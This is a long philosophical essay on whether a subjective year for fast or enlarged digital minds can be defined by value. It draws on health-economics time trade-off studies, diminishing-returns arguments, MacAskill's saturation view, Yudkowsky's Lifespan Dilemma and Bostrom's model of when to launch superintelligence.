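Lang, Attema and Lipman (2023), in *The effect of duration and time preference*, interviewed 151 UK adults by video call and asked them to value four health states over both 10 and 20 years. When people judged their own lives, the length made almost no difference. A state with moderate problems of every kind averaged 0.70 over ten years and 0.71 over twenty. Only the lowest-rated state differed clearly, at 0.45 and 0.51. Values rose with length in some earlier studies and fell in others, and *Time trade-off*, a review of the method, finds no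 consistent pattern.

People's answers to time trade-offs may be consistent even when their preferences are not. Abellan-Perpiñan, Martinez-Perez and colleagues (2024), in *Testing non-monotonicity in health preferences*, asked 90 economics students to choose between lengths of life, from zero to 57 years, in the same state of health. For at least one of the seven health states, 43 of the students wanted more years only up to a point, after which they preferred a shorter life. When they ranked the lengths instead of choosing between pairs, the number rose to 64. Time trade-offs can miss this pattern because many people seem to use a rule of thumb, naming the same fraction of whatever number of years they hear. This habit might explain the near-identical averages for 10 and 20 years in the British interviews.

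Ninety students are a small and unusual sample. But for anyone who does prefer, say, 24 years in a state to 38, the equal-value definition has the strange result that the 38 years contain fewer subjective years than the 24.

Even a constant rate wouldn't make the two definitions agree. Attema and Brouwer (2010) explain in *On the (not so) constant proportional trade-off in TTO* that people would trade at a constant rate if value were proportional to length of life, but also if it rose as some power of length. Craig, Rand and colleagues found evidence for a power in *Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality*. In their online survey, 5,367 people each made 30 to 40 choices between a longer life with health problems and a shorter one without. In the best fit, value rose as length to the power 0.415, so doubling the length of a life adds only about a third to its value. The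 power was 0.40 when questions gave lengths in days and 0.65 when they gave them in years, so the wording may explain part of the effect.

People may also care less about a year because it is further off. Yu, Roudijk and colleagues (2026), in *Valuation of the EQ-5D-Y-5L Using DCE Methods*, estimated that 955 Australian adults discounted their own future years at 17%, which makes the tenth year worth about a fifth as much as the first. Another 947, who chose on behalf of an imagined ten-year-old, discounted at 15%. Lang and colleagues found no discounting on average. In their study, 39 people preferred the good years sooner, both for themselves and for a child, and 60 preferred them later. Lang and colleagues suspect that their method encouraged patience, because it asked people to compare a life that gets better with one that gets worse.

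The choice of method can determine whether a state is rated better or worse than death. In *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference*, one state's average value fell from 0.11 to −0.29 after a correction for time preference, though individual answers varied enormously. All these figures come from questions about decades at most, so they give little guidance on what a thousand years would be worth, or on whether the last of those years would be worth less for some reason other than being far in the future.

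### Whose preferences?

The woman who valued her hour at fifty years has never been a Jupiter brain, so she would be valuing her own picture of the experience. She would have to imagine ten million thoughts in progress at once, or emotions that no human has had. People who answer health surveys can at least start from something familiar, and Lang and colleagues had theirs practise by valuing life in a wheelchair. But even in medicine, it isn't obvious whose picture we should use. *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease* reports a survey that asked patients and the general public to value the same four descriptions of the illness.

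In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that if almost everyone who knows two pleasures prefers one of them, that pleasure is the more valuable. A Jupiter brain that grew out of a human being has lived both kinds of life, so it would seem to be an ideal judge. But Mill also thought that competent judges would refuse to give up some pleasures for any quantity of a lower kind. If the Jupiter brain wouldn't trade an hour of its life for any number of human years, the equal-value definition gives no answer. The Jupiter brain also may no longer know what a human year is like. A grown woman may remember that a rattle used to delight her, but she can't recover the delight, so she would be a poor judge of how much it was worth to her as a baby.

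We could try to improve the human judge instead. The philosopher Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what she would want herself to want if she had full and vivid knowledge of her situation. David Sobel objected in 1994 that one person may be unable to know very different lives first-hand at once, because knowing one can distort her view of another. The problem is worse with a Jupiter brain, because the woman could have vivid knowledge of its experience only if we enlarged her until she could have that experience herself, and then we would be asking the Jupiter brain again.

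In *The Subject in Subjective Time*, Kalish considers an evaluator who expects to live through every life in turn, an idea that also appears in William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. She would live through both the human years and the Jupiter brain's hour, so she would have no reason to favour either. But Kalish admits that we would still need to know what a prudent person in her position cares about, which could be length, richness, pleasure or some mixture of them.

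Another possibility is to let each mind value its own life and then compare the results, but the two would have no common unit. As Bleichrodt notes, preferences fix a utility function only up to a positive linear transformation. This means that *u* and *au* + *b* represent the same preferences for any positive number *a* and any *b*. It does no harm if a single evaluator judges everything, because the ratio

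[*u*(*E*) − *u*(nothing)] / [*u*(one ordinary year) − *u*(nothing)]

is the same whatever *a* and *b* are. But suppose the top line comes from the Jupiter brain's utility function and the bottom line from a human's. We could then multiply the top line by a million without misrepresenting anyone's preferences, and the hour would last a million times as long.

So a single mind has to judge both, and we might create one by enlarging the woman gradually. At each stage we would ask how many hours at the previous stage she would accept for one hour at the present one, then multiply her answers. If she answered two at each of twenty stages, an hour as a Jupiter brain would be worth 2^20, or about a million, human hours. Small errors compound quickly, since an answer of 1.8 every time would give only about 130,000.

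Her values may also change on the way. If she starts out loving music and ends up caring mostly about geometry, she judges each of the twenty steps by slightly different standards. If we had enlarged her memory before her senses, she might have acquired other tastes and given other answers. And if we asked the finished Jupiter brain to compare its hour directly with a human hour, it might say its hour is worth ten human hours rather than a million. We would have no reason to call either answer a mistake.

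### An hour before death, and days forgotten

People on web forums have considered exchanges like these. One couldn't choose between a thousand subjective years packed into the next hour and a hundred years at the ordinary pace. Another pointed out that anyone who took the hour and then died would never see a daughter grow up and would leave a partner bereaved.

Suppose a father prefers the hundred years for that reason. On the equal-value definition, the hour lasts less than a hundred subjective years for him, even though he would live through a thousand years of thoughts and conversations in it. The definition therefore gives the wrong answer for the sped-up emulation, the easy case it was supposed to get right. Impatience could have the opposite effect, because someone who discounts by the calendar would like having all thousand years within the hour. Ordinary surveys face a similar problem.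 Hansen, Stavem and Rand (2021), in *Time trade-off with someone to live for*, studied the effect of having a partner or children because some people take them into account even when the question is hypothetical.

We could tell the father to consider only the experiences and to assume that his family will be fine either way. He should then value the thousand fast years as much as a thousand slow ones. But we know this only from matching the two runs, so his preferences add nothing to the answer. He might also reject the instruction. A reader commenting on *The Subject in Subjective Time* says they care about clock time as well as subjective time, since someone who misses a stretch of clock time may miss a chance to change something in the world.

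Memory also causes trouble for the equal-value definition, because people differ widely in how much they value days they will forget. *For what X would you be indifferent between living X days*, a question on another forum page, offers a choice between ten normal days and *X* days that you forget, each at bedtime. In one reply *X* was between 11 and 20, in another it was about 10,000, and in a third no number was large enough. By the equal-value definition, a forgotten day lasts between 12 and 22 hours for the first person, about a minute and a half for the second, and no time at all for the third.

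Yet each of them would live through the whole day before losing it. Kalish imagines a surgeon who has run out of anaesthetic and offers a drug that will make the patient forget the operation. This would comfort few patients, because they would still have to live through every minute of it. The person who gave the lowest answer also thought the answer wouldn't apply to longer periods. Little builds up over ten days, but over fifty years memory might make life better by orders of magnitude. If so, even one person's conversion rate between forgotten and remembered time depends on the length of the period.

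### Is a happy hour longer than a dull one?

How much we value an experience depends on how good it is and how much of it there is. Someone might enjoy an hour at a concert so much that she values it as highly as ten ordinary hours. Under the value-based definitions, the concert then lasts ten subjective hours, even though her brain ran at its usual speed for one hour.

If the value a person places on an experience determined its length, experiences considered worse than death would have negative lengths. Health economists have a procedure for valuing such states. Lang and colleagues put ten healthy years before ten years in the bad state and ask how many healthy years alone would be as good as the whole twenty. Someone who says four would give up six healthy years to avoid the bad decade, so the state gets the value (4 − 10)/10 = −0.6, and the decade would have lasted minus six years. The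 lowest possible value also depends on the questionnaire. It is −1 when ten bad years follow the ten healthy ones, and −0.5 when twenty do.

A benefit can be negative, but a length of time can't. If a court counted a sentence in these units, it would release a happy prisoner early, while a miserable one would have more time left to serve each evening than he had that morning. A woman with forty good years and forty equally bad ones would have lived for zero years. If the evaluator thinks that ordinary human years are bad on balance, *v*(1) is negative, and the value-unit definition gives every happy experience a negative length.

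It would help if we could divide out the quality and keep the length, as economists seem to do. But they work in the other direction. In a time trade-off, the interviewer already knows that the state lasts ten years, so an answer of seven gives its quality, 7/10. The value-based definitions start from the value and try to recover the length. If *q* is the average quality of a mind's experience, and *N* and *R* are again its subjective years and its richness, an evaluator who cares only about the total gives us

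*V* = *q* × *R* × *N*.

We know *N* for a human from the calendar and set *R* at 1, so *V* gives us *q*. We know none of the three for the Jupiter brain. Fifty years for an hour could mean that the hour is long, that it is short but very rich, or that it is short and extremely happy. We could ask the woman to compare the hour only with human years of the same quality and richness, but she would need to know *q* and *R* first. The method also assumes that people multiply these values, but *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks*, a study based on interviews with Australian adults, reports that researchers dispute whether people combine health and length of life this way.

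A defender could reply that the unit is meant to measure what matters, and that duration is only part of this. A quality-adjusted life year isn't a stretch of time either, but economists still find it useful. In a forum debate about how many life-years different efforts might save, one participant complained that such counts ignore quality. A year for a brain that devoted whole stars to enjoyment would count the same as a year for a human in extreme poverty, even though the brain's life might be far better. That complaint is reasonable if we are deciding which future to aim for, and for that purpose a unit that combines length, richness and quality is better than one that counts only years.

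But if we accept this reply, the value-based definitions don't measure how long a Jupiter brain's experience lasts. A court deciding when a sentence ends would still need some other measure, and so would anyone testing Hanson's guess about how long uploads stay sane. Two people might also give different answers about the hour only because they disagree about what is worth having, even if they agree on everything that happens in the Jupiter brain.

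The definitions would also be useless in Shulman and Bostrom's argument that digital minds could have superhuman welfare partly because they run faster. If a subjective year is defined as an amount of experience worth as much as a human year, we must know how valuable a mind's experience is before we can count its years, so the number of years cannot be a reason to think the experience is valuable.

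## Is further experience worth less and less?

The two value-based definitions agree for lives of every length only if value is proportional to years lived, and many people doubt that it is. Their doubt can rest on any of three claims: that each further year of a life adds less value than the year before, that each further enlargement of a mind adds less to the value of its years, or that an experience adds less if there have already been many like it.

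One of these claims can be true without the others. Suppose one woman spends eighty years reliving the same excellent day, which she forgets every night, while her sister fills eighty years with mathematics, music and travel. If only repetition lowers the value of experience, the sister's last year can be worth as much as her first. If the length of a life lowers it, both women's later years are worth less, however they spend them. And if we give an enlarged mind a second hundred cameras, the new views may add less value than the first hundred did, even though the mind lives no longer than before and no view repeats another.

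### Would a long life run out?

In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams made the best-known argument that a very long life must go bad. His example was Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek, who is 342 years old and bored with everything. In *Value in Very Long Lives* (2017), the philosopher Preston Greene reconstructs the argument and replies to it.

Williams thought that we need categorical desires to have a reason to go on living. A categorical desire, such as the desire to finish a novel, doesn't depend on already expecting to survive, and it can give someone a reason to survive. A conditional desire does depend on that expectation. Someone may want a dentist to fill her tooth if she is going to live, but she doesn't want to live in order to have it filled. Williams also tied a person's character to the experiences she has had and those she tends to seek out, which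 are limited in range. If she keeps her character for long enough, she will have had every experience that suits it and will become bored. Williams doubted that she would still be the same person if her character changed. He also considered a series of lives with her memory wiped between them, but thought that the later lives would have too little to do with what she now wants from surviving.

Williams's claim is stronger than diminishing returns. If he is right, the value of a life stops rising at some point, and further years may even lower it. On his view, a longer life does harm only because it uses up a limited stock of experiences and starts to repeat them. A mind that holds forty conversations at once might therefore use up its stock forty times as fast, unless the enlargement also widened its interests.

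Greene replies that boredom depends on the state of the brain, which we can change. Doctors already treat anxiety and depression with drugs, and nobody thinks a patient who recovers has become someone else. So Williams would have to show that a person can't remain herself over a long time without becoming bored, and Greene finds no argument for this. People also differ in how easily they get bored, and some seem happy to take the same walk at dawn every day, tend the garden and drink a glass of wine at sunset. The philosopher Thomas Nagel said he couldn't imagine ever becoming bored with life, and wondered whether Williams was just more easily bored.

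Greene's main objection is that experiences bore us only if they *seem* repetitive. A diner who has forgotten an earlier meal at a restaurant can find the same dish at the same table exciting. Williams compared a world without death to the Bourbons, the French royal family said to have learned nothing and forgotten nothing, but a longer life needn't come with a better memory. If memories fade slowly and life is varied enough, even an endless life might never seem repetitive. Greene suggests keeping close repetitions at least a few hundred years apart. Gradual forgetting also avoids the break between separate lives, because the person always remembers her recent past, and during that time she remembered an earlier period.

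A Jupiter brain would find this remedy harder to use. If it remembered its last million years clearly, it would need a million years' worth of variety before it could safely repeat anything, or it would have to forget on purpose.

Greene also imagines a woman who lives an ordinary life and then, instead of dying, retires to a machine that keeps her in euphoria for a very long time. He can't see how pleasure at the end could destroy the value of what she did earlier, unless death destroys it too. This is a good reason to think that a very long life need not be worse than a short one. It doesn't show that the millionth year in the machine adds as much as the first, a question Greene deliberately leaves open. He mentions the philosopher Ben Bramble's view that repeated pleasures add nothing to a person's lifetime welfare. On that view, the machine could soon stop adding to the woman's lifetime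 welfare, even if she never became bored.

### The same good day again

MacAskill has built a theory of value on the claim about repetition. In *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft on the website of the research organisation Forethought, he imagines that we could live for an extraordinarily long time and asks whether we would rather relive the best possible experience over and over or have a wide variety of wonderful ones. He thinks most of us would clearly prefer variety, even if we knew we would never feel bored. If so, forgetting doesn't solve the whole problem, because the repeated experience is worth less even to someone who doesn't notice the repetition.

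The theory, which MacAskill developed in work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, sorts experiences into types according to what they are like. An experience adds "intensity" to its own type and to very similar types, in proportion to how good it is. A saturation function then converts the intensity of each type into value. The function rises ever more slowly and never passes an upper limit. MacAskill's simplest example is

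φ(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1).

If we ignore the effect on similar types, nine units of welfare in a single type have a value of 9/10, or 0.9. Nine units spread over nine types, one in each, have a value of 9 × 1/2, or 4.5. Even nine million units in one type would be worth less than 1.

MacAskill is valuing whole worlds, not single lives, so experiences count as repetitions even when they belong to different people. An hour of a Jupiter brain's life would add less if other Jupiter brains had already had enough hours like it. He considers the reply that we prefer variety only because it helps us learn or lets us hedge when we are unsure what is valuable. He accepts both as reasons for variety, but still thinks a world of perfect copies would be missing something.

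The theory gives little support to the idea that ordinary lives have diminishing returns. MacAskill suggests that value may stay almost proportional until near-copies become extremely common. With φ(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*^10)^(1/10), for example, it is still proportional to within about one part in 10,000 halfway to the limit. He imagines that getting halfway might take 10^36 copies. Brown's sphere would need a century to make that many, even if it used all 10^34 brain-years of its yearly processing on copies of one human year. So this theory can't explain the diminishing returns in Craig and colleagues' survey.

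### Can a growing mind keep finding new things?

Williams's and MacAskill's arguments both depend on the range of possible experiences being limited. In *The Lifespan Dilemma*, Yudkowsky suggests that the range has no limit for a mind that can grow. He points out that mathematics is infinite, and so are novelty and knowledge. He also considers a mind of a quadrillion bits, which could simulate every possible mind of that size if it had 2^(10^15) times as much computing power.

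In his example, a mind of 10^15 bits has 2^(10^15) possible states, or about 10^(3 × 10^14). It could enter a new state every second for 10^(10^10) years without repeating one. If it lived for 10^(10^(10^10)) years, it would have to repeat itself, because there would be far more seconds than states. But each added bit doubles the number of states, so a mind could avoid exact repetition by growing very slowly compared with the length of its life.

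This argument also suggests that the returns from size may not diminish at all. Doubling a mind's memory squares the number of its possible states, and some of the new ones may be better than anything a smaller mind could experience. Shulman and Bostrom left open whether welfare grows faster or slower than the resources a mind needs. We can't settle this by counting states, because most of them differ only trivially, like two sunsets that are identical except for one speck of orange, and would be near-copies by MacAskill's standard. The number of states sets an upper limit on the variety of a mind's experiences, but we don't know how much of that variety is worth having.

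The rate at which a mind must grow also matters. If it needed 1% more processing power every year to keep finding life interesting, it would grow from the size of a human mind to that of Brown's sphere in less than 8,000 years. About 6,000 years later, it would need all the ordinary matter in the visible universe. A mind that needed only a fixed amount of extra processing power each year could continue for far longer.

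### Haydn and the oyster

The philosopher Roger Crisp tests the value of a long life with a 1997 thought experiment. A soul waiting to be born may choose between two lives. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who was successful, enjoyed himself and died at 77. The other is the life of an oyster, which offers only a mild pleasure, like floating drunk in a warm bath, but can last as long as the soul likes. If every year of the oyster's pleasure adds the same small amount of value, a long enough oyster life must be better than Haydn's, which many people can't accept.

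One way to avoid the conclusion is to say that the oyster's years are worth less and less, but this isn't enough by itself. Suppose that each of Haydn's 77 years is worth a thousand times as much as the oyster's first year, so that his life is worth 77,000 such years. Let the oyster's second year be worth half as much as its first, its third a third as much, and so on. The total after *N* years is

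1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*,

which is roughly the natural logarithm of *N*. This grows extremely slowly, but it has no upper limit, and after about 10^33,440 years the oyster overtakes Haydn. If instead each year were worth 99.9% as much as the one before, the total could never exceed 1,000 first years, and Haydn would always win. The oyster loses only if the total value of its life has a limit below the value of Haydn's.

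Mill's view of higher pleasures offers a different explanation. On that view, Haydn's life could be better even if the oyster's millionth year is exactly as good as its first. The oyster is poor evidence for diminishing returns because our reaction to it may be about quality. A fairer test would be to imagine giving Haydn more years of composing. Few people could judge from their intuitions about the oyster how much his thousandth symphony would be worth.

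### The Lifespan Dilemma

Yudkowsky's dilemma avoids this problem because it compares good lives with much longer good lives. You have an 80% chance of living for 10^(10^10) years, and will otherwise die within the hour. For a penny, an imaginary being called Omega offers to increase your lifespan if you survive from *N* years to 10^*N* years. In exchange, your chance of survival is multiplied by 0.999999, which reduces it to 79.99992%. Omega promises that you won't run out of memory or other resources. After you accept, it makes the same kind of offer again for free, and then again.

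Each trade looks favorable, but after about 2.3 billion of them, your chance of surviving the hour is only 1 in 10^1000. Omega then offers to restore your original gamble for another penny. You accept, and have now paid two pennies to return to the gamble you started with.

The dilemma grew out of an argument that Yudkowsky credits to Wei Dai. Dai pointed out that if the value of a life has no upper limit as it gets longer, we should swap an 80% chance of a very long life for an extremely small chance of a long enough one. If the small chance is *p*, the swap is worthwhile when the second life is worth more than 0.8/*p* times the first, and without a limit on value some lifespan always is. Someone might refuse such a swap. Yudkowsky added the chain of small trades, so that anyone who rejects the end of the chain must also reject some step that looks clearly favorable.

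Diminishing returns might seem to stop the slide. The table shows the expected value of the gamble before and after the first trade for several value functions, with death within the hour counted as zero.

| Value of living *N* years | Before the first trade | After the first trade |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | 0.8 × 10^(10^10) | 0.7999992 × 10^(10^(10^10)) |
| log₁₀ *N* | 8 × 10^9 | 0.7999992 × 10^(10^10) |
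| log₁₀(log₁₀ *N*) | 8 | 7,999,992,000 |
| *N*/(*N* + 1,000) | 0.8, less a negligible amount | 0.7999992, less a negligible amount |

A logarithm normally makes returns diminish very quickly, since each additional unit of value takes ten times as many years. But each trade turns *N* years into 10^*N*, whose logarithm is *N*, so the value still rises from 10^10 to 10^(10^10), while the chance of getting it falls by only a millionth. Taking the logarithm twice doesn't prevent this.

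We could choose a function that grows even more slowly. The original lifespan, 10^(10^10), is a tower of three tens, and each trade adds another ten. Suppose the value of a life is the height of its tower. The first trade is worth taking because it raises the value from 3 to 4, but adding a ten to a tower a million tens high raises the value by only one part in a million. You would stop after about a million trades, with a 29% chance of survival. Omega could then persuade you to continue by offering to double the height of the tower. Yudkowsky continues his story with lifespans that grow much faster and even smaller reductions in the chance of survival. If a function has no upper limit, a large enough offer will always justify another such reduction, however slowly the function grows.

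The last function in the table does have a limit of 1, and a life of a thousand years is worth half of that. The value of a life of 10^(10^10) years is so close to 1 that an even longer life can't make up for losing a millionth of the chance, so you refuse the first trade. More generally, if a sure outcome has value *V* and the maximum is *V*ₘₐₓ, no gamble with a chance of success below *V*/*V*ₘₐₓ can be better than the sure outcome.

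### What a limit costs

steven0461 and Yudkowsky, in *Lifespan Dilemma*, a short wiki entry, conclude that anyone who rejects the slide seems to need either a bounded utility function or a different rule from maximising expected utility. One such rule ignores very small chances. But it would stop you late in the slide. If you ignored chances below one in ten billion, you would go on trading until your chance of survival was only just above that.

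A limit stops you earlier but also has strange results. Suppose you value *N* years at *N*/(*N* + 1,000) and are certain to live for two billion years. If somebody offered you eternal life at a one-in-a-million risk of dying today, you would have to refuse, because eternal life would add less than a millionth to the value you already have. Anyone who enjoys being alive may find this too cautious. The choice of 1,000 is also arbitrary, since nothing in the dilemma favours it over 50 or 10^20.

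Forethought's draft gives a reason for the limit. In MacAskill's version of the series of gambles, each one has a 99.9% chance of multiplying welfare by ten. He would stop when the good outcome already contained so much of every valuable kind of experience that multiplying it by ten could add only near-copies of what was there. This is less arbitrary than choosing a number of years, but it depends on the variety worth having being limited, which Yudkowsky denies in his argument about growing minds.

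Suffering is a harder problem for this view. If the total badness of suffering is also limited, more suffering hardly matters once there has been enough of the same kind. MacAskill calls this the problem of "cheap suffering". Adding a huge amount of such suffering could improve the world if we also added one life barely worth living, even though each new victim would suffer as much as the earlier ones did. If only the total value of good experiences is limited, any risk of enough suffering, however small, can outweigh any amount of happiness. MacAskill considers his view's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest objection to it.

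Yudkowsky writes that the dilemma confuses him, and he doesn't claim to solve it. One reader imagined asking Omega for permission to kill himself if he lost his love of life. In this scenario Omega refused, because over such a long period even a tiny yearly chance of suicide would make it almost certain. The reader's worry recalls Williams. The trades look attractive only if the extra years are good, and we can't picture even the first billion of them.

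### How much is a 1,400-year life worth?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) has to put a figure on diminishing returns for lives that are long but imaginable. He asks when launching an AI far more capable than humans would be best for people now alive, given that it might kill everybody or cure ageing. He assumes that without it people have 40 years left on average. If they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years.

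In Bostrom's simplest model, value is proportional to years, so 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40. Launching at once gives a longer life expectancy than never launching if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the risk of death. This is true when *x* is below about 97%. He then adds diminishing returns with a function that economists call constant relative risk aversion. In its standard form, the value of *N* years is proportional to *N*^(1 − γ), and a larger γ means that returns diminish faster. Bostrom uses γ = 0.26, which he describes as typical of the health economics literature.

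This bend is mild. If we apply it to plain years, without his adjustments for quality and impatience, ten extra years add about 2.6 times as much to a life of 30 years as to one of 1,390. A life of 1,400 years is worth 35^0.74, or about 14, times as much as one of 40, and the highest acceptable risk is 93%, compared with 97% without diminishing returns. With the power of 0.415 from Craig and colleagues' survey, the longer life would be worth only 4.4 times as much, and the highest acceptable risk would be 77%. In Bostrom's fuller models, which include gradual progress in safety, diminishing returns lengthen the best delay but don't change the overall results much. In the web version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

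Since *N*^0.74 has no upper limit, a person with these preferences would accept all of Omega's trades. The same family of functions has an upper limit only if γ is greater than 1. But then immediate death has a value of minus infinity, so the person would refuse even the slightest risk of it, whatever the reward.

Bostrom treats impatience separately, because caring less about distant years is different from thinking that they will add less value when they come. Impatience can also limit a life's total value. At his medium discount rate of 3% a year, a life that never ended would be worth 1/0.03, or about 33 undiscounted years. Similarly, Greene says that an immortal who cared nothing about events more than a thousand years away would decide much like someone with a thousand years to live.

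Bostrom also considers a much lower limit, on which a life is like a cup that is full after about seventy years. He rejects it because people may be confusing age with the things that now come with it, such as illness, pain and loneliness. Even under those conditions, many old people want more time. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The objection about confusing age with its present conditions applies widely to evidence about long lives. When someone says that 150 years would be too many, her answer may depend on whether she pictured spending the last fifty in good health and with friends who had lived as long.

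### What does a refused gamble reveal?

Bostrom illustrates diminishing returns with a coin toss. Heads doubles your remaining life and tails kills you at once. He thinks few people would accept the bet, and that many would still refuse if heads also came with $10,000 or an extra year. If value were proportional to years, and people cared only about expected value, any such bonus should persuade them. He notes that these preferences can also be viewed as a form of risk aversion.

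We need to distinguish the two explanations. One person may refuse because she thinks her second forty years would be worth less than her first. Another may think they would be worth just as much, but be unwilling to risk the first forty on a coin toss. Let *v*(*N*) be the value of *N* years, and let *f* represent her attitude to risk, so that her choices between gambles depend on *f*(*v*(*N*)). She maximises the expected value of *N*^0.74 if *v*(*N*) = *N*^0.74 and she is neutral about risk, but also if *v*(*N*) = *N* and *f*(*v*) = *v*^0.74. Both people would therefore want about a 60% chance of heads before accepting the toss, and no other gamble over length of life would distinguish them.

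The same is true of Omega's offers. The slide from one trade to the next stops only if *f*(*v*(*N*)) has a limit, which can come from either function. Someone can therefore refuse the first trade even if she thinks each extra year would be as good as the one before.

To learn about *v* alone, we have to ask about outcomes without risk, but other preferences can still affect the answers. Craig and colleagues' survey involved no gambles, for example, but impatience may explain some of its results. We could instead ask whether it is better to give ten years to someone who would otherwise die at 30 or to someone who would otherwise die at 1,390. Bostrom points out that we might favour the first person because the years would benefit that person more, or because we think the worse-off have a stronger claim to a benefit of the same size.

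The difference matters for the woman considering an hour as a Jupiter brain. Suppose she thinks the hour is worth thirty times as much as an ordinary year, but her attitude to risk is *f*(*v*) = *v*^0.74. She would give up a guaranteed ordinary year only if her chance of getting the hour were at least 1/30^0.74, or about one in twelve. Anyone who assumed she was risk-neutral would conclude the hour was worth only about twelve times as much as the year.

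## What happens to a year defined by value if returns diminish?

Suppose that further experience does add less and less value, whatever the reason. To calculate how this affects a year defined by value, we can make the simplifying assumption that the value *V* of a stretch of experience depends only on *x*, the number of brain-years of processing in it. By the earlier count of operations, the Jupiter brain does 10^34 brain-years of processing in one year of clock time.

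Under the value-unit definition, the stretch lasts *V*(*x*)/*V*(1) subjective years. The table applies this to four value functions, each giving one brain-year a value of 1. The functions are only illustrations, because nobody has measured how the value of experience changes over such a large range.

| Value function | Jupiter brain, first clock year | Human life of 80 years | Emulation at 1,000 times human speed, one clock year |
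|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 10^34 | 80 | 1,000 |
| √*x* | 10^17 | 8.9 | 32 |
| log₂(1 + *x*) | 113 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 1001*x*/(*x* + 1000) | just under 1,001 | 74 | 500 |

Surveys of human preferences do little to narrow the range. In Craig and colleagues' survey, value rose in proportion to length raised to a power between 0.403 and 0.654, depending on the unit of time in the question. The Jupiter brain's year would last 5 × 10^13 subjective years at the lower power and 2 × 10^22 at the higher one. Changing the unit in a question about ordinary human lives could therefore make the Jupiter brain's year more than 300 million times as long.

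Steeply diminishing returns have the advantage of making the number of subjective years less uncertain. Estimates of the human brain's processing differ so much that the enlarged mind could do anywhere from 10^24 to 10^36 times as much. With a linear function, the number of subjective years is uncertain by the same factor of a trillion, but with the logarithm it only ranges from 80 to 120. However, the logarithm also reduces the number of subjective years in a human life.

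### Eighty years that last six

Under the logarithm, a person's first year lasts one subjective year, the second lasts log₂(3/2), or about seven months, and the eightieth lasts six and a half days. An 80-year life totals 6.3 subjective years, so the definition fails the test that an ordinary human should live about one subjective year per calendar year. It also fails the easy case, because it gives the sped-up emulation ten subjective years instead of a thousand.

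The bounded function in the last row discounts an eighty-year life less, because it is nearly linear over the first few decades. But it still counts a life of a thousand ordinary years as only about 500 subjective years.

We could try to fix this by using a different human year as the unit. Under the logarithm, the average year of an eighty-year life is worth 0.079. In that unit, the life lasts eighty subjective years, as it should, but its first year lasts nearly thirteen and the Jupiter brain's year lasts about 1,400. If we used the eightieth year instead, the human life would last 354 subjective years and the Jupiter brain's year 6,300. If human years differ in value, the definition depends on which one we choose as the unit.

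### What came before

The Jupiter brain's second clock year adds

log₂(2 × 10^34) − log₂(10^34) = 1

subjective year, although the machine does exactly as much in it as in the first. Even the first year is very uneven. The first second contains 88 of its 113 subjective years, and the remaining 31.6 million seconds share the other 25.

The length of a Jupiter year therefore depends on the baseline, the earlier experience that the evaluator counts. If she counts none, the year lasts 113 subjective years. If she counts thirty years of human life, it lasts 108, and if she counts a hundred earlier Jupiter years, it lasts about five days.

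Diminishing returns make it hard to add up successive periods. Two Jupiter years last 226 subjective years in total if we value each as though no experience came before it, but 114 if we value them together. If we instead count only what each year adds to the running total, we get 113 + 1 = 114, but then two identical years have very different lengths just because one came later.

Either method would cause serious problems for a court. Suppose it sentences the Jupiter brain to 120 subjective years. Served as a single term, the sentence requires 2^120 brain-years, which takes about 133 years of clock time. If the court instead imposes two terms of sixty years and restarts the count at zero for the second, the Jupiter brain serves both in about seven billionths of a second.

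### Cutting a Jupiter brain in two

The logarithm also makes the total depend on how many minds we count. Suppose we divide the Jupiter brain into two independent minds of equal size. Each gets through 5 × 10^33 brain-years in a clock year and lives 112 subjective years, so together they live about 224, nearly twice as many as the undivided brain. Dividing the brain into smaller pieces raises the total further.

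| Number of equal minds | Subjective years each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | 113 |
| 2 | 112 | 224 |
| 1,000,000 | 93 | 93 million |
| 10^34 | 1 | 10^34 |

Reducing Suffering's *Is brain size morally relevant* compares brains with works of art. It would be odd to think that cutting a large painting into four pieces multiplied its moral value by four. Under the logarithm, cutting the Jupiter brain into quarters nearly quadruples the total, from 113 to 444.

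Brains may differ from paintings here. The same essay imagines a scientist who moves half of a person's brain into another body and rewires both halves so that two people can live independently. Most people would probably think that the two deserve more concern than the original person did, though perhaps not exactly twice as much. So it isn't absurd for a division to increase value. But, like copying a person, it adds lives without making any of them longer.

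The division also has to be definite. As Reducing Suffering points out, it is unclear how many minds to count in twins with joined heads, a two-headed turtle or an ant colony. We saw earlier that distant regions of a Jupiter brain might have separate streams of experience because signals take so long to pass between them. The value-unit definition can give a number for unlike minds, as our third test requires, but under the logarithm we can't calculate that number until we decide whether the sphere is one mind or many. With a linear function, the total is 10^34 however we divide the sphere.

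### The curve cancels out

The equal-value definition seems to avoid these problems. It measures the Jupiter brain's year by the number of ordinary human years that would be as good, so *N* human years always last *N* subjective years, however quickly the value of each additional year falls.

If the same increasing function applies to both minds, however, its shape doesn't affect the answer. We need the number *N* for which *V*(10^34) = *V*(*N*), and the only solution is *N* = 10^34. Under the logarithm, for example, both sides equal 113. The square root and the bounded function give the same *N*. The definition now passes all three tests and gives the sped-up emulation its thousand years, but only because it has become a count of operations. We needn't ask the evaluator anything, and a computer that does every calculation three times still counts as living three times as long.

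Health economists had a similar problem with attitudes to risk. In *A Criticism of Healthy-years Equivalents*, Wakker (1996) showed that the healthy-years equivalent, the medical version of the equal-value definition, does not take a patient's attitude to risk into account, although Mehrez and Gafni had claimed that it does. In one of his examples, a patient faces five years of hoarseness followed by five years without speech. She finds this as good as a gamble with a 97% chance of ten healthy years and a 3% chance of death. She also finds the gamble as good as 9.5 healthy years for certain, so her healthy-years equivalent is 9.5.

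A more cautious patient might insist on a 99% chance before accepting the gamble. But if she ranks the certain outcomes the same way, she will also think this safer gamble is as good as 9.5 healthy years. Her caution affects both steps equally, so it doesn't change the result. Wakker concludes that we can work out healthy-years equivalents from a person's utility function, but not the other way around.

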